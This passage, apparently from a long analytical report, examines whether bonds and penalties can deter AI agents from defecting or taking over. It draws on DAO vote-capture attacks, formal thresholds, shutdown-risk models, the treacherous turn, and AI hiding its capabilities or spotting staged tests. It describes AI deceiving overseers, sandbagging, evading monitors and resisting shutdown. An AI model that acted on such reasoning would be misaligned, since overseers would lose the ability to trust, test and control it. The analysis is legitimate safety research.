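| In favor, before the last 34 minutes | 118,600 |
| In favor, during the last 34 minutes | 563,591 |
| In favor, total | 682,191 |
| Margin of victory | Less than 50,000 |

The paper suggests extending the vote if it reaches quorum only near the end, or accepting only votes against a proposal in the final stage. Either rule would probably have stopped this attack by giving opponents time to respond. But the second would also let a large holder block an honest proposal at the last minute, when its supporters could no longer vote for it.

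*Balancing Security and Liquidity* proposes another defense, which gives less weight to tokens that a voter acquired recently. Suppose a token gains its full voting weight only after 30 days. In the earlier example, someone who borrows tokens for one day would need 6 million, six times as many as exist. But borrowing 200,000 tokens for the full 30 days would still work and would cost only 126,000. The rule also does little to stop patient buyers like those at Compound, and it makes honest newcomers wait for their full vote.

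A veto adds a judge who doesn't depend on the vote. After the attack, Compound appointed someone to veto harmful proposals. ENS, the DAO behind a naming system for Ethereum, considered a similar council because a takeover could cost less than its treasury was worth. The treasury was growing while holders were assigning fewer of their tokens to active voters. Under the ENS proposal, anyone can end the council's power after two years. This limits how long a small group can block everyone else, but an attacker can also wait until the veto can be removed.

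A veto can stop a captured vote from returning a bond to an agent that broke the agreement, but whoever holds the veto can also block a justified forfeiture. An agent could then keep its bond by winning over a few council members instead of thousands of token holders.

Vetoes and delays make a vote harder to capture, whereas a cap limits what an attacker can gain by capturing it. The oracle or DAO keeps the value at stake below the cost of capturing the vote, which for Polymarket could mean turning away its biggest markets. The cap has to fall when the token's price does. It also has to cover all open disputes together, because an attacker who controls the vote can decide every one of them. If capturing the vote costs 4.2 million and each dispute is worth 100,000, the oracle can safely handle 41 disputes at a time, but it can't safely handle any if the attacker can borrow the votes for 4,200.

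## At what level of capability does a bond stop restraining an AI agent?

Most of the attackers who took over DAO votes needed money more than skill. An AI agent might also escape enforcement through skill, for instance by finding a flaw in the contract that holds its bond or by deceiving the people who judge it. That kind of attack has no listed price, but greater skill raises the agent's chance of success, and a bond deters only while that chance is low enough.

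### The threshold

Suppose an agent that cooperates gets V and its bond back. If it attempts a disabling defection and succeeds, it gets W and keeps the bond as well. If it fails, it loses the bond B and suffers a further penalty F, such as a shutdown or the loss of future work. Let s be its chance of success. Defection then pays better on average when

$$sW-(1-s)(B+F) > V, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad s > \frac{V+B+F}{W+B+F}.$$

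The fraction on the right is the threshold. Take V = 10, W = 1,000 and F = 0. Without a bond, the agent defects as soon as its chance of success passes 1 percent. A bond of 100 raises the threshold to 10 percent, and a bond of 980 raises it to 50 percent. More collateral always raises the threshold, but if W is larger than V, the top of the fraction stays smaller than the bottom and the threshold never reaches 1. Solving for the bond gives

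$$B = \frac{sW-V}{1-s}-F.$$

| Chance of success | Bond needed to deter (V = 10, W = 1,000, F = 0) |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 980 |
| 0.9 | 8,900 |
| 0.99 | 98,000 |
| 0.999 | 989,000 |
| 1 | no finite bond is enough |

When an agent has a 99 percent chance of defecting successfully, the bond has to be 98 times as large as the prize. The required bond grows without limit as that chance approaches 100 percent, because an agent that succeeds keeps its bond. If the enforcer could still collect after a successful defection, a bond of just over 990 would deter even an agent that was certain to succeed, because success brings only 990 more than cooperation.

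In terms of odds, the agent defects when

$$\frac{s}{1-s} > \frac{V+B+F}{W-V},$$

so making the bond ten times larger makes the required odds roughly ten times longer. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent's odds of success double every year. A bond of 980 works until the odds are even. A bond of 8,900 works until they are 9 to 1, about three years later, and a bond of 98,000 adds another three and a half years. A larger bond therefore buys time, but each extra year costs about twice as much as the one before.

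The s in the formula is the agent's own estimate. With a bond of 980, an agent that puts its chance of success at 60 percent will try even if the true chance is 20 percent. The enforcer will then probably collect the bond, which may compensate a victim but won't have prevented the attempt.

### A stronger agent also has more to win

So far W has stayed at 1,000 however able the agent is. A more capable agent could probably do more with whatever it seized, and it would also earn more by cooperating. Suppose V and W both grow in proportion to capability while the bond stays at 980:

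| Capability | V | W | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 9.8% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 2.0% |

As an agent becomes more capable, its chance of defecting successfully rises and the chance of success it needs for defection to be worthwhile falls, so the two meet sooner than they would if only one changed. To keep the needed chance at 50 percent, the bond would have to grow as fast as the agent's capability.

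Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, gets a similar result from a model of bargaining. Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, and the AI cares only about its own output. With all the resources and full human cooperation it would produce κ. If bargaining breaks down, it produces only a fraction θ of that, and humans can also impose a cost K on it. The AI will therefore leave a share x to humans only if

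$$\kappa(1-x) > \theta\kappa-K, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad x < (1-\theta)+\frac{K}{\kappa}.$$

The right-hand side is human leverage. Its first part, 1 − θ, is the AI's dependence on what people supply, such as labor, chips and electricity. Its second part is the penalty people can impose, relative to what the AI can produce. Let x_h be the share that would leave humans as well off as they were before AI. If leverage does not exceed x_h, the AI will reject any agreement that makes humans better off than they were before AI.

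Suppose humans need 20 percent of the resources, the AI loses 10 percent of its output without humans, and humans can impose a penalty of 20. If the AI can produce 100, their leverage is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, above the 0.2 they need. If it can produce 1,000, the same penalty adds only 0.02, and the total of 0.12 is too low. Humans would then have to be able to impose a penalty of more than 100, or more than 200 once the AI no longer needs them.

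Growth can also reduce the share of resources humans need, because AI makes the resources humans hold more productive. In the version of the model that Mohseni uses for calculations, doubling that productivity halves the share. In the example, humans would then need only 10 percent, and leverage of 0.12 would be sufficient. But sufficient leverage only makes a good agreement possible, and an AI with strong bargaining power may still push humans below their old standard of living.

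People also have this leverage only if the AI can't replace them. If several groups can supply the same chips, they undercut each other until each gets no more than it would without an agreement. An enforcer that threatens to withhold something from an AI agent therefore needs to control every source of it.

Mohseni also considers a population of AI variants, in which generous variants leave resources to humans and selfish ones keep everything. The selfish variants grow faster unless monitors take enough from them. Suppose the generous variants give up 20 percent, and monitors catch 80 percent of the selfish ones and confiscate half of what they hold. The selfish variants' expected loss is 40 percent, so they die out. But if the monitors come from the same population, detection gets worse as the selfish variants spread. Once they make up more than half of the population, their expected loss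 drops below 20 percent and they take over. Olken's example of corrupt officials, who become safer as more of their colleagues take bribes, has the same kind of tipping point.

These results depend on Mohseni's assumptions that AI becomes less dependent on people as it improves and that its output grows faster than the losses people can impose on it. Either assumption could be wrong. New kinds of human work might keep appearing, and an economy full of AI might have weak points that make a shutdown more damaging to the AI as well. Competition may also restrain an agent that nobody can punish, as in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025).

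### Fear of shutdown as a motive

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) attributes the gap between V and W to the agent's interest in continuing to run. The agent earns 1 in each period it operates. It values a reward one period away at γ times an immediate one, so a γ close to 1 describes a patient agent. While people control the agent, they shut it down with probability p in each period. The agent can end their control for good at a one-time cost C, which takes one period and always succeeds.

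Staying under control is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)) to the agent, and taking over is worth γ/(1 − γ) − C. Taking over therefore pays if C is less than

$$C^{*}=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

With γ = 0.99 and a shutdown risk of 1 percent, this is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75. The agent would give up almost 49 periods of reward to get rid of a 1 percent risk, because that risk halves the value of its future. The formula gives very different answers for other levels of risk:

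| Shutdown risk per period | Value of staying under control | Highest cost at which takeover pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | Takeover never pays |
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 8.0 |
| 1% | 50.25 | 48.75 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 89.8 |

With no risk of shutdown, the agent would lose by taking over, even if a period of missed reward were its only loss, because it would gain nothing in return. The risk of shutdown is its only motive, partly because Saklakov's agent can use its freedom only to continue the same work. An agent that wanted the resources for something else would have a motive to take over even if nobody planned to turn it off.

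The p in the formula is the risk that an agent that behaves well is shut down or retired anyway. An enforcer that shuts agents down only after a proven breach keeps p close to zero and removes the motive to defect. An enforcer that often makes mistakes, or retires every agent after a year, makes cooperation worth less, just as false accusations make a pension worth less to an honest official.

Distrust can therefore be self-fulfilling. Suppose the agent would lose 20 by taking over. It cooperates when the risk of being shut down is 0.1 percent, but if people become nervous and the risk rises to 1 percent, it does better by taking over. Saklakov argues that no peaceful equilibrium exists if the agent would lose nothing by taking over and both sides know this, since people would then do best to shut it down first.

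The cost C differs from a bond because the agent incurs it even when the takeover succeeds. Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, so a bond that the agent loses only after failure would have no effect. Suppose instead that the takeover can fail, that failure ends all the agent's rewards and forfeits the bond, and that C is zero. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the agent needs a 51 percent chance of success to justify a takeover with no bond, 67 percent with a bond worth 50 periods of reward, and 96 percent with one worth 1,000.

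The formula supports only a weaker claim than Saklakov's conclusion that a capable, far-sighted AI that isn't aligned with human values will turn to confrontation by default. Even the patient agent facing a 1 percent risk prefers to cooperate if a takeover subtracts 50 from its payoff, and an agent with γ = 0.5 cooperates even when the risk is 50 percent and a takeover subtracts nothing.

### What else the agent has to weigh

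In the second essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith argues that an AI will go rogue only if it prefers its best "rogue" option (its best plan for gaining power that people didn't intend it to have) to its best peaceful one. Showing that power would be useful to the AI isn't enough. Its preference depends on the chance of success (s), how much it wants what success would bring (W), how bad failure would be (B + F), and how good the peaceful option is (V).

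Carlsmith adds the agent's inhibitions, meaning its dislike of what it would have to do along the way. One of the examples is an employee who considers hacking into her company's payment system. She may be confident of getting away with it and still not do it, because she doesn't want to steal. If the agent suffers this cost, I, whether or not it succeeds, the threshold becomes

$$s > \frac{V+I+B+F}{W+B+F}.$$

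Saklakov's cost of confrontation would go in the same place. V and I appear only in the numerator, so unlike a bond, they can raise the threshold above 100 percent. With the original numbers and a bond of 980, an inhibition worth 500 raises the threshold from 50 to 75 percent. An inhibition worth 990 or more keeps the agent from defecting even if success is certain.

High capability can weaken inhibitions too. An agent with many ways to take over may find one that avoids whatever its inhibitions cover, such as lying or hurting someone. With a decisive strategic advantage, s is close to 1 and I may be close to zero, so the agent defects if it prefers the result even slightly. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for expecting an AI takeover get much of their force from this extreme case. In less extreme cases, whether the agent defects depends on details, including the bond.

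Carlsmith finds it plausible that a single AI could gain such an advantage if capabilities rose very fast, but doesn't assume it will. Slightly weaker AIs would already exist, and people could use them to improve security and watch the newest system. That would keep s down, provided the weaker AIs didn't join in or defect on their own.

Some agents never weigh these incentives. To seek power as a means to something else, an agent has to make plans, stick to them and care about results far enough ahead. An agent with ten minutes to finish a piece of code gains nothing from computing power that would take an hour to seize, so its W is small.

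### Making cooperation worth more

Improving the peaceful option is the obvious alternative to a larger bond, and how much it helps depends on how W compares with V. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that a state would need odds of about 3 to 1 of winning the race before it would break an agreement to limit AI, given a payoff of at most 1.5 for winning and at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. If cooperation is worth 1 and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0, the threshold is 1/(0.9 × 1.5), or 74 percent. The threshold is high even without a bond because winning is worth only a little more than cooperating.

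An AI agent's goals might have this shape too. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* considers agents for which each additional unit of resources matters less than the one before. Suppose a takeover had a 50 percent chance of bringing 1,000 units of resources and would bring nothing otherwise. An agent that values resources in proportion to their amount would want an offer of at least 500 to cooperate. An agent that values them by their square root would accept 250. At a 99 percent chance of success, the two agents would want 990 and 980. This kind of risk aversion lowers the required offer most when the outcome is uncertain, and hardly at all when the agent is almost sure to win.

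The agent also has to believe the offer. *A very simple model of AI dealmaking* includes the AI's estimate of the chance that people would try to keep their promise. If an agent values resources linearly and estimates that chance at 50 percent, a promise of 500 units is worth 250 to it. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* warns that a powerful AI that always values having more would ignore an offer and try to take over. Weaker systems have more reason to accept.

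In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, a later essay in the series, Carlsmith similarly concludes that limiting what an AI can do, and what it can gain by doing it, is most promising for systems short of superintelligence. By the time people build superintelligent systems, they will probably also need reliable ways to shape what those systems want. A bond is one way to limit an AI's options, and it too is most useful before superintelligence.

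### Do most goals lead to power-seeking?

All this assumes that W is larger than V. The usual reason to expect that is instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, which Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized in 2021. In a simplified version, an agent can shut down, which leads to one permanent outcome, or stay on and choose among four others. If the five outcomes are given different values at random, shutdown has the highest value one time in five, so staying on is best the other four times. More generally, Turner and colleagues proved that under certain conditions most ways of assigning the values favor keeping more options open.

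Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to using such theorems to predict behavior. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Showing that power would help an agent therefore doesn't show that the agent will pursue it. The argument for catastrophe must also show that the agent will pursue enough power to disempower humanity, which is harder still.

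The theorem is also limited to keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would go on to gather resources at the expense of others. An agent could keep its options open without disempowering anyone.

Thorstad also shows that counting outcomes can lead to absurd results. Suppose we replace the single shutdown outcome with 20 harmless ones that the agent can never leave, such as different ways of counting sheep. If values are assigned at random, one of those 20 is the best outcome in five-sixths of cases, so we should expect most agents to choose to count sheep. If that is right, the danger has an easy fix. But if it is wrong because a real agent would regard all 20 outcomes as much the same, then counting outcomes was a poor guide to what agents want in the first place.

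Thorstad's most important point is that nobody assigns an agent's values at random. Someone who helps an old woman across the street could in theory have had values that favored robbing her, but the fact that there are many more ways to harm her than to help her doesn't show that this person nearly became a robber. An agent's values come from training, so predictions about them have to draw on evidence about training. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) makes the related objection that the theorems don't account for designers' choices.

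This is a good reason not to infer a probability of defection from the theorems, but it doesn't show that training will produce agents with harmless values. Thorstad argues that current language models understand moral reasons well, and reports that GPT-4o refused to infect everyone with tumors to cure cancer faster. But an answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what an agent would do with real power and a high chance of success.

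*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly defends instrumental convergence. It proves that agents with randomly chosen goals tend to prefer more power under several definitions of power, but also that no definition can rank every pair of options. For example, suppose there are three possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 60 percent, leaving 20 percent for each of the rest. An agent that dislikes only one outcome does better with the first option, which guarantees an acceptable result, than with the second, which gives it an 80 percent chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome does better with the second option, which gives it a 60 percent chance of that outcome instead of 50. Without knowing the agent's goals, we can't say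 which option gives it more power.

This problem mostly disappears near absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Almost every agent in Tarsney's framework would want that, unless its peaceful prospects were already very good or it had to give up a great deal to make the attempt. Tarsney says the most interesting case is an agent with a limited chance of gaining power and severe consequences if it fails. An agent with a bond is in this position, but Tarsney doesn't calculate how often such agents would seek power.

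If Thorstad is right, fewer agents will have a W larger than V, and fewer will need a bond to keep them honest, but the bond is no more effective against the agents that do need one.

### Which of these numbers can anyone measure?

An enforcer knows how much money is in the bond and can estimate how often it shuts down well-behaved agents. It can also partly measure an AI system's dependence on people by checking which supplies and repairs the system still needs them for. The other quantities are much harder to measure.

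Nobody can yet read V or W off an AI agent. They depend on what it wants, and a stated preference may not match what it would do. The same is true of how much it minds losing the bond or being shut down. Small errors would matter less if the threshold were insensitive to them, but it isn't. With V = 10, B = 980 and F = 0, the threshold changes with W as follows:

| What the agent gains by succeeding, W | Threshold |
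| --- | --- |
| 100 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

Testers can measure some of the skills that contribute to s, such as finding flaws in smart contracts. But nobody can safely rehearse a takeover against everyone who might resist it, and the agent may hide its abilities while it waits for a better chance of success. Its own estimate of s may also differ from the testers'.

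Even with a perfect description of the agent's goals, it can be hard to verify that the agent would lose by defecting, because, as Saklakov points out, working out an agent's best plan can be computationally intractable. To allow for error, Saklakov counts an incentive to confront people as significant only if it exceeds 5 percent of the value of cooperating, and admits that this figure is "somewhat arbitrary".

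These gaps matter least for an agent with a narrow job. If it can reach only one account, containing 1,000, it can steal at most 1,000, whatever it wants the money for. An agent that can copy itself, earn money elsewhere or change its developer's systems has no such obvious limit on W, so nobody can calculate the bond that would restrain it.

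## Would an AI agent cooperate until it could win, and could anyone tell?

If nobody can calculate the bond that would restrain an AI agent, an enforcer might judge the agent by its past behavior. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, explains why this could fail. In his story, early AI systems cause accidents, such as a driverless truck crashing into oncoming traffic. Smarter systems cause fewer, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then test a far more general system in a sandbox, an isolated environment. Its behavior improves as its intelligence grows, so they let it out, with disastrous results.

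Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. The AI cooperates more as it gets smarter, until it strikes "without warning or provocation" and starts to reshape the world according to its own values. According to Alignment Forum's *Treacherous Turn*, a strong agent no longer needs to seem friendly because it can take what it used to trade for and can resist people who want to shut it down or modify it.

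The agent need not have planned this from the start. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do so only by giving helpful answers and making money. Later it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would be more reliable. A search of the early system for a hidden plan would have found nothing, because the AI had not yet formed one.

Bostrom also describes an AI that doesn't mind being terminated, because it expects its makers to give the next system similar goals. It might malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers trust its successor more. An agent like this could forfeit its bond on purpose, and the enforcer who collected the bond would be helping its plan.

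### A shopkeeper with a kill button

Stuart Armstrong reduced the argument to a small game in *A toy model of the treacherous turn* (2016). An agent called L wants hearts, and a shopkeeper called S wants crystals. When L drops a crystal into a hole, S uses a machine to give it a heart. L could get more hearts by running the machine itself, so S surrounds the machine with ice. S also has a button that kills L, resets it and takes away many of its hearts. The map also contains a bow whose arrows can break ice and kill S. S can't ban the bow because L needs it to reach some of the crystals, which are also behind ice.

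The heart penalty works like a bond, S is the enforcer, and shooting S is a disabling defection. Armstrong observes that precautions make misbehavior harder but also make its consequences worse. Without the ice and the button, L would walk to the machine and leave S alone, but because of them L has to kill S first.

In the game, S can stay in control with a simple rule, such as forbidding L to bring the bow within range. This works because S can see the bow and knows what it does. In a world with countless possible weapons, S may not recognize one. Armstrong's turn requires that L can defeat S, knows how and wants to. S must also be unaware of this, and L must know that S is unaware.

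Armstrong also suggests how L might learn to hide things without initially wanting to deceive. Suppose L gets crystals faster by being rude to other agents, but S treats rudeness as a warning sign and shuts down agents that show it. If S copies the agents that perform best, the survivors will be rude in ways that S can't find in their code. The same methods of hiding can later conceal dangerous goals, and whenever S detects one method, agents with a better one gain an advantage. Armstrong acknowledges that the step from small deceptions to dangerous ones is an assumption.

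*Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues, 2025) examines whether learning programs make this turn. It starts with Michaël Trazzi's 200-step version of the game. For the first 100 steps, L's arrows kill S only half the time, and L loses ten hearts for a miss. After that, L has a bow that never misses. Trazzi's simple learning program worked for S for 100 steps and then shot S. But it had memorized a sequence of moves, and it failed if anything changed, even its starting position.

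Ashcraft and colleagues then trained neural networks in a version of the game with varying layouts. The networks never learned the turn, even though it would have earned them more, because they stopped exploring once they could collect crystals. The researchers produced the turn only by rewarding some networks for attacking whenever L had the perfect bow, and by training another to imitate a scripted agent that attacked in the same situation. When the bow appeared partway through a game, these agents switched correctly 75 to 89 percent of the time.

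So an agent that learns by trial and error may never discover the turn, even when turning would benefit it. This applies less to the AI in Bostrom's story, which could work out that an attack would succeed without trying one first. Trazzi's program could also shoot S in game after game until it got the timing right, which a real AI probably couldn't do.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose an enforcer holds bonds from 100 agents. Eighty mean well and never cheat. Ten are hostile but patient, and will cheat only once nobody can collect the bond. The other ten are impulsive and cheat on 5 percent of jobs. The enforcer catches all cheating and removes the agents responsible.

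After 100 jobs each, almost all the impulsive agents have gone, since each had only a 0.6 percent chance of lasting that long. All ten patient agents remain, and they now make up 11 percent of the group instead of 10. Their records are identical to those of the agents that mean well, so further clean jobs won't separate them. (Ben had the same trouble with Ada in the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues.)

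A bond that works well makes the records even less informative, because it restrains impulsive agents too. If it cuts their cheating to 0.1 percent of jobs, about nine of the ten will still have clean records after 100 jobs. Agents that would cheat without a bond then make up 19 percent of those with clean records, instead of 11 percent. The enforcer therefore learns almost nothing from the records about what will happen when the bond is gone.

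### When does waiting pay?

A patient agent takes a risk by waiting. Suppose an attempt to take over today would succeed with a probability of 60 percent, and an attempt in a year with a probability of 90 percent. Success is worth 1,000, failure costs the agent a bond of 100, and a year of honest work earns 10. An attempt today is worth 0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 100 = 560, and one next year will be worth 890. Let r be the chance that the agent loses its opportunity before then, in which case it gets its bond back but gains nothing more. Waiting is better if

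$$10 + 890\,(1-r) > 560, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad r < 0.38.$$

The agent could lose its opportunity if a rival AI takes power first, its developer replaces it with a newer model, or retraining changes what it wants. Replacement matters less to an agent that expects its successor to share its goals. The agent's decision also depends on how much waiting would improve its chance of success. If a year's wait would raise that chance only to 65 percent, the agent would act today whenever r was above 11 percent.

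States face a similar choice. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that standard models predict that rising states keep the peace while their relative power grows, yet Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they entered the Second World War. A rising power may still strike early if it expects its situation to get worse for some other reason. An AI that is improving quickly but has an announced retirement date would be in that position.

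A larger bond makes the agent more patient:

| Bond | Value of an attempt today | Value of an attempt next year | Waiting pays if r is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 600 | 900 | 34% |
| 100 | 560 | 890 | 38% |
| 500 | 400 | 850 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 76% |

If r is 50 percent, the agent acts today without a bond and waits with a bond of 500. The bond lowers the overall chance of a takeover from 60 to 45 percent, because the agent loses its opportunity half the time. But it also lowers the chance of a failed attempt, which would have warned everyone, from 40 to 5 percent. A bond too small to prevent defection can therefore still be useful, provided that people do more with the extra year than take reassurance from the agent's record.

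### Why the weaker side might act first

People who expect an AI to grow stronger also have to decide whether to wait. James Fearon analyzed this problem for states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some peaceful division would always leave both better off. They may still fail to agree on a division if one side is growing stronger and can't credibly promise to keep today's terms.

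*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a version that is easy to illustrate with numbers. Suppose two sides divide an income of 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy 20 percent of it. The rising side has a 20 percent chance of winning a war today but will have a 70 percent chance later. If the declining side fights today, it can expect 0.8 × 80 = 64 a year. If it waits, the rising side can expect 0.7 × 80 = 56 from a war and will accept no less, which leaves the declining side 44. If both sides care mainly about the long run, the declining side attacks now.

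A permanent split of 70 to 30 would be better for both, since a war today gives the rising side only 16. But once it is stronger, the rising side will want 56 instead of 30, and the declining side knows this. In general, war follows between patient sides if

$$\Delta\,(1-d) > d,$$

where Δ is the increase in the rising side's chance of winning and d is the fraction that war destroys. With d = 0.2, any sudden increase of more than 25 percentage points is enough.

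Fearon argues that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it never expects the other side to attack. This can happen without either side misjudging the other or wanting a war. One of his examples is German leaders' fear of growing Russian power in 1914, though he doubts that this fear alone caused the war. He also notes that a rising side may do well to limit its own growth to avoid giving its rival a reason to attack.

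A bond would solve the problem if the rising side stood to lose more than 26 a year (56 minus 30) by breaking the agreement. But someone would have to be able to collect it after the rising side had grown stronger, and a disabling defection makes that impossible. Repeated dealings may not help either. Fearon compares the situation to that of two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can deter the other by threatening to retaliate, because whoever is shot first will be dead.

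In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies this theory to AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. Such systems could gain power quickly by getting more data and computing power, developing abilities suddenly, or improving themselves. People might attack to prevent this, or the AI might expect them to and attack first. Because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the two sides may also disagree about who would win, and each could then reject terms the other considers generous.

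Some agreements would shift power between people and AI. An AI that accepts an off-switch has a weaker position in every later negotiation, and so do people who let an AI improve itself. Posting a large bond could also weaken the AI if it gives people control over resources that the AI needs. Goldstein recommends measuring capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow and increasing trade between people and AI. The analysis doesn't cover AI so powerful that it would lose almost nothing by fighting.

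### Halting and hiding

People can also act first without fighting. In Mohseni's two-period model, people can halt the development of more capable AI after the first period and keep their existing agreement. They halt if they expect a worse agreement later. Some of these halts leave both sides worse off than a later division that was available. An AI that could commit itself to such a division would prevent those halts.

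Making the AI care more about people doesn't steadily reduce the problem. Mohseni works through an example with many combinations of the AI's later bargaining power and its later independence from people:

| Weight the AI gives to human welfare | Combinations with a halt that costs both sides |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 43% |
| 0.998 or more | None |

An AI that cares moderately about people already offers them a good agreement in the first period, so they have more to lose by continuing. The percentages depend on the example's numbers and aren't estimates of how likely a halt is. Mohseni recommends building commitment devices while people can still halt development, because later the AI will have more power over the terms. But even an early device has to bind an AI that may eventually outthink its enforcers.

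People can halt an AI in time only if they know how capable it is. In Mohseni's model, highly capable systems have a reason to hide their ability, whatever their goals. Suppose half of these systems are aligned, meaning that they care about people. An aligned system is worth 10 to people and a misaligned one is worth −30. The average value is −10, so people would halt any system they knew to be highly capable. If continuing is worth 10 to the system, and tests expose 30 percent of the systems that hide their ability, then hiding is worth at least 0.7 × 10 = 7. Every highly capable system will therefore hide its ability if what it gives up by hiding is worth less than 7 to it. This includes the aligned systems, because people would otherwise halt them too.

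Test results then don't reveal which systems are highly capable, and evidence of hiding isn't evidence of bad intentions. This result holds only if highly capable systems are fairly rare. If a less capable system is worth 5 to people, the limit in this example is 42 percent, because above that people would no longer trust a low score enough to continue.

The aligned systems in this model care about people's welfare but have no objection to deceiving them. A system that did object would have more reason not to hide its ability and might reveal it, so concealment would again be evidence about a system's values. Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone. An enforcer who sets bonds by capability has a similar problem, because even an honest agent would have a financial reason to do badly on the test.

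### Would there be warning signs?

The researcher Matthew Barnett objects that existing language models don't fit Bostrom's story. He argues that they are already general AI systems, and that they do what people want rather than pretending to until they are strong enough to attack. If he is right, their good behavior is evidence about their goals, and it would be wrong to dismiss it just because a treacherous system would behave the same way.

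This is a strong objection for systems that can't yet plan such a deception. If a hostile system of this kind had a 2 percent chance of misbehaving in each test, it would have less than a 2 percent chance of passing 200 tests in a row, so a clean record should greatly reduce our suspicion. We have to observe present models to learn whether they are this unguarded, and Mohseni cites a study showing that language models can at least be made to underperform on purpose. A clean record is also weaker evidence about a later system with different training. And it doesn't rule out a turn like that of the AI with the happy sponsor, which behaved well without pretending until it found a new option.

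Hostile systems might also give themselves away. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, argued in 2016 that an AI with limited resources would find it easier to learn human values than to fake them, because maintaining a set of lies quickly becomes complicated. On this view, people would see clumsy attempts at deception long before a competent one. The Alignment Forum page replies that many tasks reward an AI for becoming more capable, while few reward it for having exactly the same goals as a human, so an AI might become skilled at deception before it acquires good values.

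Early attempts are more likely if many hostile agents judge their chances differently. If each of 300 agents had an independent 1 percent chance of badly overestimating its strength, there would be a 95 percent chance of at least one premature attempt. But copies of the same model may all make the same judgment, which would make them more like one agent than 300. Large bonds would also discourage attempts with poor odds, which are the most likely to fail and give a warning.

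Power may shift too slowly to give either side a reason to strike first. Powell describes a later result of Fearon's about states that bargain over territory, where each concession strengthens the side that receives it. If small concessions cause only small shifts in power, the two sides never fight. Each time, the rising side demands just enough to leave the other indifferent between conceding and fighting. An AI that gains power as people grant it permissions and resources could be in the rising side's position.

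An AI can gain power through research without anyone's consent, so the speed matters more. In the earlier example, war destroys 20 percent of the income. Suppose that people value each year 10 percent less than the one before, and that each year they give the AI only what it could expect from a war. They then do better by keeping the peace as long as the AI's chance of winning rises by less than about 2.8 percentage points a year. A rise from 20 to 70 percent would have to take at least 18 years for peace to remain the better choice. Their share would still fall from 84 to 44 percent, but they would have time to notice problems and strengthen the enforcer.

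### Opportunities that might be tests

An agent that sees an opportunity to defect may not know whether it is real. If people have staged it as a test, the enforcer is still in place and will collect the bond. Let t be the probability the agent assigns to the opportunity being a test, and s its probability of success if the opportunity is real. Its overall probability of success is then s(1 − t), which it has to compare with the threshold from the previous section.

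Even an agent that is certain it could win a real attempt could lose its bond if the opportunity turns out to be a test. If cooperating is worth 10 and a successful defection is worth 1,000, a bond of 8,900 deters an agent that sees a 10 percent chance of a test. If people stage nine convincing tests for every real opportunity, the agent should put that chance at 90 percent, and a bond of 100 is enough. Even with that many tests, the bond for a very large prize has to be about a ninth of the prize, which nobody could post if the prize were control of the world.

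The tests have to be hard to recognize. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. After each mutation, Ofria tested the organism in a separate environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test and stop reproducing during it. Ofria then made the test inputs match those of the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up reproduction, and some organisms began performing them only part of the time, which gave them a chance of passing the test and reproducing faster afterwards.

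The organisms couldn't plan, so selection can find ways around a test without planning. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking how fast each line of organisms reproduced in the normal environment and deleting the fast ones. An enforcer can do something similar with small, repeated cheating, but it can't wait to see a real takeover before responding.

A capable agent could also investigate before acting. It might check whether the money in an account can actually be spent, or whether the people it has supposedly deceived are behaving normally. People may be able to stage a convincing chance to seize a single account, but it would be far harder to stage a chance to disable every possible enforcer. An agent that knows people often fake opportunities may also doubt their promises to reward it for cooperating.

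## Do present AI systems behave as these models assume?

To make a treacherous turn, an agent must notice when nobody can punish it any longer, be able to get past the enforcer, and attack because it expects to gain. Researchers have tested whether language models respond to the end of a game and whether they can break smart contracts. In 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems and switched off monitoring, but mostly for reasons that the models in the earlier sections leave out.

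### The last round of ten

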